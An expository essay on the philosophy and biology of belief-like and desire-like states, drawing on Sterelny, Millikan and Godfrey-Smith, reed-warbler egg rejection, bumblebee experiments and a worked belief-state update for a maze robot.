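# Why agents in complex environments might need belief-like and desire-like states

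## Reflexes, beliefs and desires: the terms of the question

Animals, robots and game-playing programs all have to turn what they sense into action. One way is to connect a cue directly to a response, roughly as cockroaches do. When a cockroach's sensory hairs detect a gust of air, such as the one a striking toad pushes ahead of it, the cockroach runs. It also runs from a rolled-up magazine or a draught of the right strength. Another way is to have internal states that affect which response follows the cue. A rabbit that notices a fox may bolt, slip into cover, or keep feeding with its head up, and its choice can depend on where it remembers the burrow to be, what foxes have done before and how hungry it is.

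Why are there agents like the rabbit, when the cockroach does well enough? An agent here is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. A common answer is that varied and changeable surroundings favour agents with internal states that record how things are and what is worth getting. This answer uses several terms that philosophers, animal psychologists and computer scientists use differently.

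### Detection systems and internal representations

The philosopher Kim Sterelny calls the cockroach's arrangement a *detection system*, a mechanism that links one specific cue to one specific response. Spurrett (2015), in *The Natural History of Desire*, a critical study of Sterelny's account, suggests that perhaps no real organism has a detection system in the strict sense, since some of Sterelny's own examples show flexibility in what triggers the behaviour or in what the animal then does. The idealisation is still useful as a baseline. Sterelny contrasts it with an animal that registers a predator and may then flee, approach, or carry on with heightened vigilance, perhaps depending on its own condition.

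Learning alone does not take an animal beyond detection systems. Ruth Millikan, a philosopher who explains representation in terms of biological purpose, gives an example in *Varieties of Purposive Behavior* (2021). Suppose a friend smiles whenever you blink, and you come to blink more often. Your blinking now has the purpose of producing smiles, but you do not blink because you think of that purpose, consciously or otherwise. *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) draws on a review by Clint Perry, Andrew Barron and Ken Cheng that lists classical conditioning (learning that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicts food) in the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A worm that has learned a new cue may still have only a link between that cue and a response.

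On that reading, it would lack an *internal representation*. Millikan means by this an inner model, in a very abstract sense: a range of possible inner states that correspond by some rule to possible states of the world, or to possible goals, and that other mechanisms in the animal use to get things done. Her example is the honeybee's dance. When the long axis of the dance rotates, the direction of nectar it represents rotates by the same angle. Some bees produce the dance, and others react to it in a way that takes them to the nectar. The dance is not cognition, because it happens outside the bees. But if one body contained such a map, along with its producer and its user, Millikan would count the result as a primitive thought. The use matters as much as the correspondence, so tree rings are not representations in this sense: they correspond to past summers, but no part of the tree uses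 them.

A *belief-like state* is an internal state that tracks how the world is and can guide many different actions. A rabbit's record of where its burrow is counts as belief-like if the rabbit can use it to escape a fox, shelter from rain and get home at dusk. A *desire-like state* sets which outcomes an agent pursues, and how strongly, and combines with belief-like states to select actions. Hunger is desire-like if it sends the rabbit to whichever patch it remembers as having clover, by whichever route is open, but not if it only triggers chewing.

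Neither term implies language or consciousness. Millikan says that her primitive thoughts need not be conscious and lists several ways they may fall short of human thoughts. Bee dances, for example, have no negation. Two bees that dance differently at the same time do not contradict each other, because there may well be nectar in both places. An animal whose inner states were like this would have representations, but no English sentence could translate them accurately. The terms therefore cover more here than in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, where the belief-like attitudes are believing, suspecting, expecting and the like, and the desire-like ones include wishing and hoping.

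Reflexes, beliefs and desires are terms for what goes on inside an agent, which an observer can misjudge from its behaviour. In *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis*, Seth recalls Konrad Lorenz's observations of mother ducks. Lorenz grouped the things a duck does with her ducklings as parenting, then discovered that quite different stimuli triggered each of them. The duck needed no inner state concerned with parenting, or even with the duckling. Her responses were linked only by being directed at the duckling, which was a single object to the observer.

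### Two directions of fit

Belief-like and desire-like states relate to the world in opposite ways, which philosophers call *directions of fit*. A belief should match the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world matches it. The usual illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe and is retold in Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995). A list of groceries may be an inventory of what somebody has bought, or it may be a shopping list. If an inventory does not match what is in the bag, the inventory is wrong, but if a shopping list does not match, the shopper has bought the wrong things.

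The two lists could be identical, because they differ only in what happens after a mismatch. An agent without language could therefore show the same difference. *Direction of fit*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a robot that shook people's hands. The robot started with a prior expectation about the handshake, and a single parameter determined how far it would revise that expectation once it was holding a hand. When the parameter was low, the robot did not revise its expectation and gripped forcefully. Raising the parameter made the same internal state less like a desire and more like a belief, until the robot revised its expectation completely and its handshake was passive and weak.

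Millikan ties each direction to function. A representation is *directive* when its job is to guide the mechanisms that use it so that they bring about what it represents. It can have this job even if it rarely or never succeeds. Perhaps most desires go unsatisfied, and the desire to square the circle always will. A representation is *descriptive* when it must be true for the mechanisms that use it to succeed in their own jobs. My belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet can help keep me dry in the normal way only if there is an umbrella there.

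Some philosophers think that Anscombe's example conflates several intuitions, and that direction of fit explains less than its supporters hope. The functional argument depends on only a modest part of the idea. A well-working agent revises a belief-like state that fails to match the world, whereas a desire-like state that fails to match gives the agent a reason to change something in the world.

### Pushmi-pullyu representations

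Some representations both describe the world and direct action. Millikan calls them *pushmi-pullyu* representations, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories, and her plainest example is a hen's food call. The call is directive because its function is to bring the chicks to the food, and descriptive because it can perform that function only if there is food where the hen is calling. It directly triggers the chicks' movement toward the food. They presumably do not first form a belief that food is there, retrieve a desire to eat, and draw a conclusion.

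Inner states can work in the same way. Millikan mentions evidence that a bee carries a map of its surroundings in its head, and that watching a dance leads it to mark the nectar on this map. If the bee only ever uses the mark to fly to the spot and collect nectar, the mark is still a pushmi-pullyu representation, however map-like it is. I find this the most useful case in her paper because it shows how little would have to change for the mark to start behaving like a belief. The bee would only have to use it to plot a short cut to somewhere else as well, or ignore it when the hive has enough nectar.

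The frog's "fly detector" is at the lowest end. It is a signal in the optic nerve that fires when something fly-like crosses the frog's view, and it triggers a snap of the tongue. Millikan rejects translating the firing as either a report of a fly or an order to snap. To report a fly, the firing would have to contrast with other possible signals, such as one for the absence of a fly or the presence of a cat, and the detector has no such signals.

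Millikan argues that a pushmi-pullyu representation is more primitive than a belief or a desire, rather than a combination of the two. To act on a purely factual representation, an animal has to combine it with a goal, and to act on a pure goal, it needs facts about how to reach it. So an animal must already be capable of practical inference, which means combining a fact and a goal to arrive at an action, before it can benefit from representing them separately. The hen's chicks need no such capacity. Millikan adds that evolution often turns a structure with several uses into several structures with one use each, and concludes that beliefs and desires probably came later, by separating out of pushmi-pullyu representations.

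The requirement for practical inference is the stronger part of this argument. The observation about evolution is a rule of thumb, and Millikan traces no lineage in which the separation took place. She also thinks the older design survives. She suggests that a human intention both directs what a person will do and describes the person's future so that they can plan around it, since a second copy of the same information would waste space.

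Marc Artiga raises a more technical objection in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*. Millikan's view belongs to a family called teleosemantics, which explains what a representation is about by the functions of the mechanisms that make and use it. Artiga argues that adding the pushmi-pullyu claim to the core of teleosemantics implies that *all* representations are pushmi-pullyu, including human beliefs, so the contrast between pushmi-pullyu states and beliefs disappears. One reply is that the reasons for believing in pushmi-pullyu states do not depend on any particular theory of content, so a conflict would count against the theory. That seems right for the present question. Whatever fixes the content of the chick's inner state, the chick's wiring determines whether that state leads straight to one action or must combine with a separate goal before the chick acts.

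### The environmental complexity thesis

Peter Godfrey-Smith offered a general account of what might have favoured the separation in his 1996 book *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature*. His *environmental complexity thesis*, stated in the opening chapter, *Naturalism and teleology*, is that "the function of cognition is to enable the agent to deal with environmental complexity". Cognition here covers perception, memory, decision making and the internal representation of the world.

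He defines complexity as heterogeneity. In the book's definition, quoted by Seth, a thing is complex when it has many different states or does many different things, and simple "when it is all the same". A cave at constant temperature is simple in that respect, unlike a tidal pool. But heterogeneity makes cognition useful only if the variation affects the organism's well-being and has a stable relation to things the organism can observe. Suppose that some berries on a bush are poisonous and others are safe. If colour is correlated with poison, an animal benefits from tracking colour. If nothing perceptible is, being clever doesn't help the animal avoid the poisonous berries.

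According to the thesis, environmental complexity is necessary for cognition but not sufficient, since many organisms live in varied surroundings without much of a mind. The 1996 review in Times Higher Education noted that the thesis is also compatible with several theories of how thought works. An animal's ability to cope with a complex environment is therefore not enough to show that it has belief-like states.

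Godfrey-Smith traces the idea to two earlier philosophers. Herbert Spencer, in Victorian England, described a universal movement from homogeneity to heterogeneity, in which living things continually adjust their inner organisation to relations outside them. Godfrey-Smith prefers the version of the American pragmatist John Dewey, who held that thinking belongs to a world that mixes the regular with the uncertain, and that organisms solve their problems partly by altering their surroundings.

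### Two senses of "function"

In the thesis, the "function" of a trait is the effect that explains why the trait exists. In living things, the explanation usually involves natural selection. Hearts also make noise, but their function is to circulate blood, because that effect kept hearts in existence. Millikan calls biological function "historic survival value", which she admits is crude. Because function depends on history, a trait can have a function that it seldom performs, or that it cannot perform at all in a damaged individual. The eyeblink reflex, for example, may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye.

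In the other sense, a part's function is what it currently contributes to some capacity of the whole system. A bicycle mechanic who asks what a spring does wants to know this, and does not need the spring's history. Pumping blood is the heart's function in both senses. The two senses differ for a part that has just begun to do something useful by accident, and for a part that has lost its old use.

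Both senses are legitimate, but they call for different evidence. Suppose that engineers train an artificial neural network to steer a robot and find a pattern of activity in it that varies with the position of the nearest wall. If the robot starts hitting walls when they disrupt the pattern, they have shown what the pattern contributes, but not that anything selected it for that purpose. Training may itself be a kind of selection, and for some methods the comparison is close, but the pattern makes the same contribution either way. The contribution sense therefore covers built and trained agents as well as evolved ones. A claim about why rabbits or people came to have belief-like states needs the historical sense and is harder to establish.

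### Policies, models and habits

Computer scientists and psychologists have a separate vocabulary for much the same subject. A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action for each situation or history it may be in. Running when there is a gust and staying put otherwise is a policy, and so is a chess master's entire way of playing. Even a very simple agent can therefore have a policy, and the term doesn't specify what inside the agent produces the behaviour.

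A *world model* is information that predicts what will follow from each action in each situation. A rat has a simple one if it has learned that the left arm of a maze leads to water and the right arm to food. *Model-based control* means choosing actions by using such a model to predict their consequences. A thirsty rat using it goes left because it predicts that left leads to water. *Model-free control* means choosing by stored values or responses learned from past reward. A rat using it goes left because going left has been rewarded. The two rats usually behave alike, but they differ if someone swaps the food and water and lets them see the change without running the maze. The model-based rat can go right at once, while the model-free rat must first go left a few times and find no water. A stored value combines what an action leads to with how good that outcome is, so it becomes outdated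 when either changes.

Daniel Dennett made a similar distinction in a ranking of minds that Godfrey-Smith discusses. His *Skinnerian* creatures try actions out and repeat the ones that work. His *Popperian* creatures test actions internally first and discard the bad ones without carrying them out.

Psychologists draw a related distinction between goal-directed and habitual action. *Goal-directed action* depends on the expected outcome and its current value, so someone who has gone off coffee stops walking to the coffee machine. *Habitual action* is triggered by the situation, whatever the outcome's current value, so if the walk is a habit, the same person may still go to the machine at the usual time. According to Spurrett, Sterelny's account of preference relies on a version of this distinction due to the psychologist Tony Dickinson. Goal-directed action is a pattern in behaviour. It tends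 to go with model-based control, which is a way of computing what to do, but an experiment that demonstrates the pattern has not yet identified the computation behind it.

### Why an intermediate state must earn its place

A reflex needs only a simple detection system, which, as Spurrett observes, therefore takes few resources to build and run. It is also fast, because the signal passes straight from cue to response. A cockroach that paused to judge whether a gust of air came from a toad would sometimes be right to stay, but would sometimes be eaten before it decided. Where the world is regular enough, a fixed bias can serve instead of knowledge. An animal that flees from every rustle wastes some effort, but it may need to know very little about what causes the rustles. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, by Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, contrasts the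 complexity idea with signal detection theory, the mathematical study of decisions under noise, which suggests that cognition exploits regularities in the environment by containing biases.

Unlike the cockroach, the rabbit has to form a record of where things are and keep it up to date, and the record will sometimes be wrong. Millikan argues that a pure description is also useless until the animal has a goal for it to serve and some way of combining the two. Motivation does not always require representation either, since thirst sends an animal to drink without any representation of what drinking is worth. Defenders of the more elaborate design therefore have to explain what a state between sensing and acting lets an animal or a machine do that a few more reflexes could not do faster and with fewer resources.

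## Following one condition of the world through many cues

Sterelny's first answer, in his 2003 book *Thought in a Hostile World*, concerns the reflex's dependence on a single cue. He argues that a single cue can be ambiguous or faked by another organism, and that acting on a misleading cue harms the animal. An animal that combines several cues makes fewer mistakes. Selection therefore favours *robust tracking* (following one condition of the world by integrating several different cues) when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks of the extra machinery.

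As Spurrett points out, ambiguity and deception alone are not enough to predict how an animal will evolve. Better control will evolve only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks and the lineage has some way of developing it.

### Transparent, translucent and hostile environments

Sterelny calls an environment *transparent* when the cues an animal can detect correspond simply and reliably to what matters to it. *Decoupled Representation* (2005), a philosophy blog post, mentions ants that invariably carry a corpse out of the nest when they detect the oleic acid it gives off as it decays. If hardly anything else in the nest smells of oleic acid, the ants don't need a second cue to recognize a corpse.

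In a *translucent* environment, the cues an animal detects correspond in more complex ways to what matters to it. Two equally dangerous snakes may look different, while a harmless one may look like either of them. The animal can't sort the snakes correctly by any single marking, even though nothing is trying to mislead it.

In a *hostile* environment, other organisms falsify the cues. Some fireflies find mates by approaching their own species' flash sequence, and predators lure them in by copying it. Ants attack intruders that lack the colony's chemical signals, so parasitic beetles mimic those signals, along with the gestures that get ants to hand over food. Common cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of other birds, frequently reed warblers, and the eggs often resemble the host's. Soon after hatching, the cuckoo chick throws the host's own eggs and young out of the nest.

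Whether an environment is transparent or hostile depends on the animal's senses and needs, so the same marsh can be transparent to a warbler looking for reeds and hostile to the same bird inspecting its eggs. Sterelny's main example of robust tracking is how the warbler decides whether to reject an egg. It is sensitive to the egg's size, colour and shape, when the egg appeared, and whether a cuckoo has recently been near the nest.

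### How much several cues add

Suppose that 5% of the eggs in warblers' nests are foreign, and that a warbler has one cue, such as an odd size, that is right 80% of the time. In this invented example, 80% of foreign eggs look odd, but so do 20% of the warbler's own. Out of 1,000 eggs, 50 are foreign, and 40 of those look odd. Of the other 950, 190 look odd too. So only 40 of the 230 odd-looking eggs, or about 17%, are foreign.

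The warbler could also use two more cues that are just as good, such as the egg's colour and the time it appeared. We assume that the cues are independent, meaning that among foreign eggs, and likewise among the warbler's own, an error in one cue doesn't make an error in another more likely.

| Cues that all point to a foreign egg | Foreign eggs, out of 50 | Own eggs, out of 950 | Chance that such an egg is foreign |
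|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| Two | 32 | 38 | 46% |
| Three | about 26 | about 8 | 77% |

This applies Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, and is easiest to follow in odds. The odds that an egg is foreign start at 1 to 19. Each cue is four times as common among foreign eggs as among the warbler's own, so it multiplies the odds by four. After three cues, the odds are 64 to 19, a probability of about 77%.

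A warbler that ejects an egg only when all three cues agree can be more certain that the egg is foreign, but it catches only about 26 of the 50 foreign eggs, whereas a warbler using one cue catches 40. A warbler that acts on any two of the three cues misses about 10% of foreign eggs and wrongly suspects about 10% of its own, compared with 20% of each for a warbler using one cue. Whether combining cues reduces both kinds of error therefore depends on the rule for combining them.

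It also depends heavily on the cues being independent. If all three always err together, the second and third add nothing, and the probability stays at 17%. Suppose instead that for one egg in ten, poor light or some other shared cause makes the second and third cues repeat the first. The probability after three agreeing cues then falls from 77% to 51%. If this happens for half of the eggs, it falls to 25%. Three independent cues would all be wrong about only 8 in 1,000 of the warbler's own eggs, so even an occasional shared cause of error can account for most of the false alarms.

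This is especially a problem in hostile environments, because a good mimic fakes several cues at once. A cuckoo egg that matches the warbler's eggs in colour probably matches them in markings too. Evidence from a source other than the egg, such as the sight of a cuckoo at the nest, is therefore more useful than another detail of the shell.

### Cheap errors, costly errors and base rates

Sterelny thinks that when a mechanism drives one specific behaviour, selection can favour a higher error rate, provided that the errors do little harm. McKay and Efferson describe the same principle, which evolutionary psychologists call error management theory. Behaviour that avoids the more harmful kind of error can be advantageous even if it produces more errors in total.

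Autzen (2017) argues in *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution* that this claim, in its general form, commits the *base-rate fallacy*, the mistake of ignoring how common something is to begin with. Suppose a warbler loses one chick when it ejects one of its own eggs and three when it keeps a cuckoo's egg. Although keeping a cuckoo's egg is the worse error, whether the warbler should eject every egg that looks odd on one cue depends on how many eggs are foreign. If 5% are foreign, this policy saves 120 chicks per 1,000 eggs but loses 190, so the warbler would do better never to eject anything. If 20% are foreign, the same policy saves 480 chicks and loses 160.

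The same numbers give a rough idea of when robust tracking is an advantage. At 5%, a warbler that waits for three independent cues saves about 77 chicks per 1,000 eggs and loses about 8, a net gain of about 69. Selection would favour it over a warbler that accepts everything if the extra perception, memory and watchfulness lost it fewer chicks than that.

Autzen's example compares two mechanisms for detecting a predator. The first raises a false alarm on 5% of the occasions when there is no predator and misses 10% of predators. The second raises a false alarm on 10% of those occasions and misses 5% of predators. Escaping a predator or feeding undisturbed is worth 1 unit of fitness, a needless escape 0.5, and a missed predator 0.1. If a predator is present half the time, the second mechanism does better, with an average payoff of 0.953 against 0.943. If a predator is present 1% of the time,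 it does worse, with 0.950 against 0.974. With these payoffs, the second mechanism does better when predators are present more than about 36% of the time.

The criticism is correct, but it applies to a stronger claim than Sterelny's wording commits him to. He writes that selection "can" favour the mechanism with more errors, while Autzen tests the claim that it does so if and only if those errors are the less harmful kind. Autzen also repairs the stronger claim by adding the condition that all the relevant states of the world are equally probable. One could instead define the "cost" of an error to include the base rate, but Autzen rejects this as unintuitive and inconsistent with how biologists use such terms. The criticism doesn't affect the argument for combining cues, because a calculation like the one for the eggs already includes the base rate.

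A warbler's egg detector can be biased without much harm if its only effect is to eject eggs. But when a state guides many behaviours, no one direction of error is relatively harmless for all of them, so Sterelny expects selection to favour reliability instead. Autzen's model partly supports this. Mechanisms can err through false alarms or misses, and neither of the predator mechanisms is more reliable than the other on both. But if two mechanisms differ only in how often they miss a predator, the one with fewer misses has the higher expected fitness in the model. The exception is the extreme case where the animal's behaviour is equally random whatever its internal state, because accuracy then has no effect on what it does.

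More surprisingly, the pressure for reliability in Autzen's model weakens as the link between state and behaviour loosens, which is the opposite of what one might expect from Sterelny. This is partly because of how the model represents a loose link. Background information sometimes leads an animal that has detected a predator not to avoid it, but in the model this information is never a good guide to when staying put is the better choice, so the animal gets the disadvantages of flexibility without the benefit that is supposed to explain it.

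### Egg rejection in reed warblers

Reed warblers adjust how often they reject foreign eggs to the local rate of cuckoo parasitism. Lindholm (1999), in *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism*, put painted resin eggs into nests at four British sites. Cuckoos had parasitised none of the nests on record at two Welsh sites, 0.3% at a third, and 9% at Wicken Fen in Cambridgeshire. The warblers rejected the resin egg more often where parasitism was more common. Genetic differences are an unlikely explanation, because the sites are within about 300 km of one another and young warblers settle nearly 50 km from their birthplace on average.

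Lindholm also worked out how many mistakes a warbler can afford. Let *p* be the chance of parasitism, *x* the clutch size, *r* the chance of correctly rejecting a cuckoo egg, and *b* the number of its own eggs that the warbler breaks in doing so. A warbler that tries to reject cuckoo eggs does exactly as well as one that accepts everything when its chance of wrongly ejecting an egg from an unparasitised nest is

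*pr*(*x* − 1 − *b*) / (1 − *p*).

With a clutch of four and field estimates of 0.19 for *r* and 0.3 for *b*, this comes to about 0.5% when cuckoos parasitise 1% of nests, and about 5% at Wicken Fen, where they parasitise 9%. When cuckoos are rare, a warbler must be extremely accurate for rejection to be worthwhile.

In *Combining personal with social information facilitates host defences*, Thorogood and Davies (2016) tested whether warblers at Wicken Fen combine two sources of evidence about cuckoos. At the time, cuckoos were parasitising only about 5% of nests there. Each of 82 pairs saw one painted wooden model at its own nest and another on a neighbour's territory, where recorded alarm calls drew the pair over. Each model was either a cuckoo or a harmless parrot, giving four combinations. The researchers then painted forty brown spots on one of the pair's own eggs and checked the nest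 three days later.

Fourteen pairs rejected an egg, and rejection was significantly more common only among pairs that had seen a cuckoo both at their own nest and at a neighbour's nest. Two of the fourteen threw out an unpainted egg and kept the painted one, so the mistakes in the calculation do happen.

Pairs that saw two cuckoos might have been more alarmed than pairs that saw one, so Thorogood and Davies ran a second experiment with 32 pairs. Some saw a cuckoo once at their own nest and once at a neighbour's, while others saw one twice at their own nest. Rejection was again more common when the evidence came from both places (*p* = 0.034). There were only eight rejections, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that the variety of the evidence mattered as well as the amount.

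A cuckoo next door is evidence that one is active in the area, and a cuckoo at the nest is evidence that it has found this particular nest. Neither sighting is conclusive, because cuckoos look like hawks and a female may inspect a nest without laying in it. The earlier work that Thorogood and Davies review also fits the Bayesian picture. The sight of a cuckoo at the nest was enough to increase rejection when cuckoos parasitised 20% of nests, but not when they parasitised fewer than 5%. Lindholm likewise found that a stuffed cuckoo at the nest had no effect at the two sites where she tried it, which had no parasitism at the time.

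*Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses* reports how reed warblers at Wicken Fen responded to model eggs in 1985 to 1986, 1997 and 2012, as cuckoo numbers fell. The warblers are now much less likely to eject an egg than they were in the 1980s, according to a University of Cambridge account of the work.

### Bumblebees that recognise a shape by touch or sight

The warbler experiments show cues adding up to a decision. In principle, separate senses could also draw on the same stored information, so that an animal could learn about an object with one sense and recognise it with another. In *Bumble bees display cross-modal object recognition between visual and tactile senses* (2020), Solvi, Gutierrez Al-Khudhairy and Chittka trained bumblebees to tell cubes from spheres. One shape held sugar water and the other bitter quinine. Some bees learned by touch alone, in darkness, and others by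 sight alone, with a barrier that kept them from touching the objects. The researchers then tested each bee with the sense it had not used in training.

Bees that had felt the shapes could tell them apart by sight, and bees that had seen them could tell them apart by touch. Solvi and colleagues conclude that this requires internal representations of shape that are independent of any one sense. However, the bees spent a smaller share of their time on the rewarded shape when the test switched senses than when it didn't. This is some reason to doubt that sight and touch draw on exactly the same record, though it does not undermine the basic finding.

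Related experiments have had mixed results. In *Bumblebees distinguish floral scent patterns*, bees that had learned a spatial pattern of scent then preferred the same pattern when they could see it. In *Cross-modal transfer in visual and nonvisual cues in bumblebees*, bees could learn patterns of warm spots and patterns of dark spots, but did not transfer what they had learned from either kind to the other. Both papers used flat patterns rather than solid objects, so they neither replicate nor refute the work on cubes and spheres. The second does show that bumblebees can't transfer every pattern they learn from one sense to another.

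It is also unclear how much the senses have to share an internal representation. In *Evidence for Independent Processing of Shape by Vision and Touch*, Miller and Sheinberg (2022) had people compare shapes by sight, by touch and across the two, and found evidence that the two senses process shape separately. People, and perhaps bees, could recognize a shape across senses by comparing two separate records.

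### A belief-like state or a better trigger

Combining cues does not by itself produce a belief-like state, because the output may still be a single action. A small circuit could add a fixed amount for each of three cues, an odd size, an odd colour and the recent presence of a cuckoo, and eject the egg if the total passed a threshold. With suitable amounts, it would do the calculation for the 5% case exactly, and the threshold could vary with the local number of cuckoos. But nothing else in the bird could use the total. The circuit is a detection system with a better input, and Autzen groups robust tracking with detection systems as having a "tight link" to behaviour.

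The circuit might still contain a representation. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* defends the idea that even a fixed response may depend on the information a sensory state carries. On that view, the total would represent a foreign egg, but a belief-like state must also be able to guide many different actions.

In *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, a discussion of Sterelny's book, Papineau (2004) suggests that a state is belief-like if it leads to different responses when combined with different motivations. An animal that recognises a fruit tree may climb it when hungry and lie in its shade when hot. This behaviour can still mislead an observer, since the animal might be reacting to the fruit in one case and the shadow in the other. Frogs seem to rely on separate cues in roughly this way, using different visual information to catch prey, avoid obstacles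 and escape from looming threats. Damage to the visual system can remove one of these abilities while leaving the others.

Reed warblers are harder to classify. Lindholm saw birds peck violently at a model egg, up to 100 times in half an hour, and then keep incubating it. At Wicken Fen, warblers that pecked the egg went on to reject it, but at the sites with little or no parasitism, those that pecked were no more likely to reject it than to accept it. Recognition evidently does not always lead to rejection. But the model eggs were solid resin, and Welsh birds were more willing to reject a real egg painted brown, so the birds may all have had the same response and differed only in how long they kept it up.

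Evidence of a cuckoo next door can make warblers more likely to mob a cuckoo, and it also contributes to their rejecting an egg. The warblers might keep one record of local danger and use it for both defences, or two separate mechanisms might receive the same input. Thorogood and Davies found that two of the ten pairs that mobbed the model cuckoo rejected an egg, compared with three of the eight that did not mob. They consider the defences independent, but eighteen pairs are too few to rule out a connection.

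The bees' performance is more suggestive because touch and sight supply such different signals. But the bees only had to approach the shape that had held sugar, and a trained connection from either sense to a common "approach" response could be enough for that. In a stronger test, bees would learn a shape by touch, and researchers would then change what the bees needed and see whether they used the shape for something else.

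Robust tracking may still matter for the evolution of beliefs. According to *Decoupled Representation*, Sterelny grants that a state based on a single cue could in principle guide many behaviours, but he thinks such a state is unlikely to evolve. An error in a state that guides many behaviours can spoil every decision that depends on it, whereas a faulty trigger spoils only one response.

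## States not tied to a present stimulus or a single response

Combining cues can improve a warbler's judgement of an egg, but the judgement may still last only as long as the cues are present, and it may lead only to ejecting the egg. Sterelny uses the term *decoupled representation* for an internal state that tracks the world without having the function of controlling one particular behaviour. Other philosophers care more about independence from the present stimulus. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* describes a camp that accepts representational explanations of behaviour only when the behaviour is independent of a specific stimulus. A state can have either kind of independence without the other, and it can also be independent of any one sense.

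### Three kinds of decoupling

If a rabbit froze for a minute whenever it heard a hawk's cry, the state keeping it still would outlast the cry, so it would not be tied to a present stimulus. But only sound could trigger that state, and freezing would be its only effect.

A rabbit might run whenever it sees, hears or smells a fox, and stop as soon as it no longer senses one. Its fox-detecting state doesn't depend on any one sense, but the state ends when the stimulus does, and its only effect is to make the rabbit run.

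Sterelny illustrates a state that isn't tied to any one action with a vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle, a large African bird of prey. As Papineau reports the example, the monkey may hide, get ready to fight or just become more alert, depending on other circumstances. Suppose that the monkey can recognise eagles only by sight, and forgets about this one when it flies behind a hill. Its recognition can still contribute to any of several actions, but it depends on one sense and on an eagle being in view.

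The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors defines a stricter kind of independence from the stimulus. He calls a representation *detached* if it stands for something that isn't present and no recent situation triggered the representation. The frozen rabbit's state is not detached, because a cry triggered it a moment ago. A person planning next week's dinner has detached representations of the guests.

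### When perception alone is not enough

An agent may need states that outlast their stimulus when two situations look the same but call for different actions, because no rule based on current perception alone can do well in both.

Suppose a robot starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze, with food in either the left or right arm. A light at the entrance shows which arm. The robot then goes down a corridor where it can't see the light, and at the end it must turn left or right. The junction looks the same wherever the food is.

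A memoryless robot's only possible rule at the junction is to turn left with some probability *q*. If the food is equally often on each side, the robot's chance of finding the food is ½*q* + ½(1 − *q*), which is 50% whatever *q* is. Sharper cameras or more training would not help. If the food were on the left 70% of the time, the robot could find it 70% of the time by always turning left, but the light would still not help.

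A robot that stores one reading of a perfectly reliable light always finds the food, but it need not store the reading in memory circuits. It could stay close to the left wall after a left light and the right wall after a right light, then react to the nearer wall at the junction. The argument proves that something has to carry the information down the corridor, and here the robot's position does.

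Suppose next that each reading of the light is correct only 80% of the time, and that the robot takes two independent readings. Both are correct 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time (64/68). They disagree the other 32% of the time, and the robot can only guess. Its overall score is therefore 64% plus half of 32%, or 80%, the same as with a single reading.

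The second reading is useful only if the robot can respond when it conflicts with the first. If the robot goes back for a third reading whenever the first two conflict, its score rises to 64% plus 80% of 32%, or just under 90%. To do this, it must store how strong its evidence is. A robot that stored only "turn left" would not know when to go back.

### The belief state and its update

In control theory, a *belief state* is a probability distribution over the hidden states of the world, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. For the robot, it consists of two numbers, the probability that the food is on the left and the probability that it is on the right. After each action *a* and observation *o*, the agent calculates a new belief state *b*′ from the old one, *b*:

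b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The terms are as follows:

- b(s) is the probability the agent gave to state *s* before acting.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the world moves from *s* to *s*′ when the agent does *a*. Multiplying it by b(s) and adding up over every possible *s* (the Σ) gives the agent's prediction for *s*′ before it looks.
- O(o | s′, a) is the chance of observing *o* if the world is now in *s*′. It raises the probability of states that would make the observation likely.
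- P(o | b, a) is the overall chance of the observation, which is the top line added up over every *s*′. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that the food is in the left arm. The food doesn't move, so the prediction step changes nothing. A first reading of "left" raises the belief to 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), which is 0.8. A second raises it to 0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), which is about 0.94. In the corridor, everything the robot sees is equally likely whichever arm holds the food, so its belief stays at 0.94 until it reaches the junction.

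An agent's memory of a changeable world should allow for changes the agent hasn't seen, as well as preserve what it saw. If somebody might move the food, the robot should become less confident of the food's location even though it sees nothing new. With a 10% chance of a swap during each metre of corridor, its confidence falls from 94% to 85% after one metre and 78% after two, and continues towards 50%.

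Autzen applies a one-step version of the same rule to a cockroach's wind detector and finds that, as with the warbler's odd-looking eggs, most alarms would be false if predators were rare. A biologist can work out these probabilities, but the calculation doesn't imply that the cockroach represents them, and the cockroach runs whether or not it does.

The update formula contains no term for reward, so the robot's belief about the food would be just as useful if it wanted to avoid the food or tell another robot where to look. In this respect, a belief state is a very pure case of a belief-like state. But the robot does not need one in this maze. If it will only ever collect food at this junction, it could store a tendency to turn left, along with the strength of that tendency, and do equally well. The need to remember supports decoupling states from the stimulus, but decoupling them from action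 requires a separate argument.

### Response breadth

Sterelny accounts for that second kind of decoupling through *response breadth*, the capacity of one internal state to contribute to several different behaviours. The monkey's recognition of an eagle has response breadth because the monkey's response also depends on what else it notices and knows. Spurrett, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, explains how Sterelny combines response breadth with robust tracking, which gives a state several sources of information. A lineage that evolves both has relatively enduring states with many inputs and many possible effects, which Sterelny calls decoupled representations. They may support only modest inferences, and the animal need not be able to introspect them.

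Sterelny also says that decoupled representation is "nothing but very broad-banded response". The blog post *Decoupled Representation* questions this with two cases. One animal might choose among many responses by reacting to immediate cues, each suited to one job. Another might consult its long-term memory to choose between only two options. The first case shows that a large repertoire is not enough, because the same state has to contribute to the different responses. The second is a counterexample only if "decoupled" means independent of the present stimulus, because a memory used only to settle one choice is still tied to that choice.

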